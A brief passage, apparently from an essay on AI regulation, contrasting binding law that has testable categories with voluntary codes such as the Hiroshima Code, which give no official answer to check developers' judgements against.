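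Raposo's objection does not apply to the voluntary texts, because they have no deadlines to postpone. They are also harder to test. Schnitzer and colleagues could build their tool because the Act has categories that a legal expert can check. If two developers judge the same model differently under the Hiroshima Code, there is no official answer to compare their judgements with.
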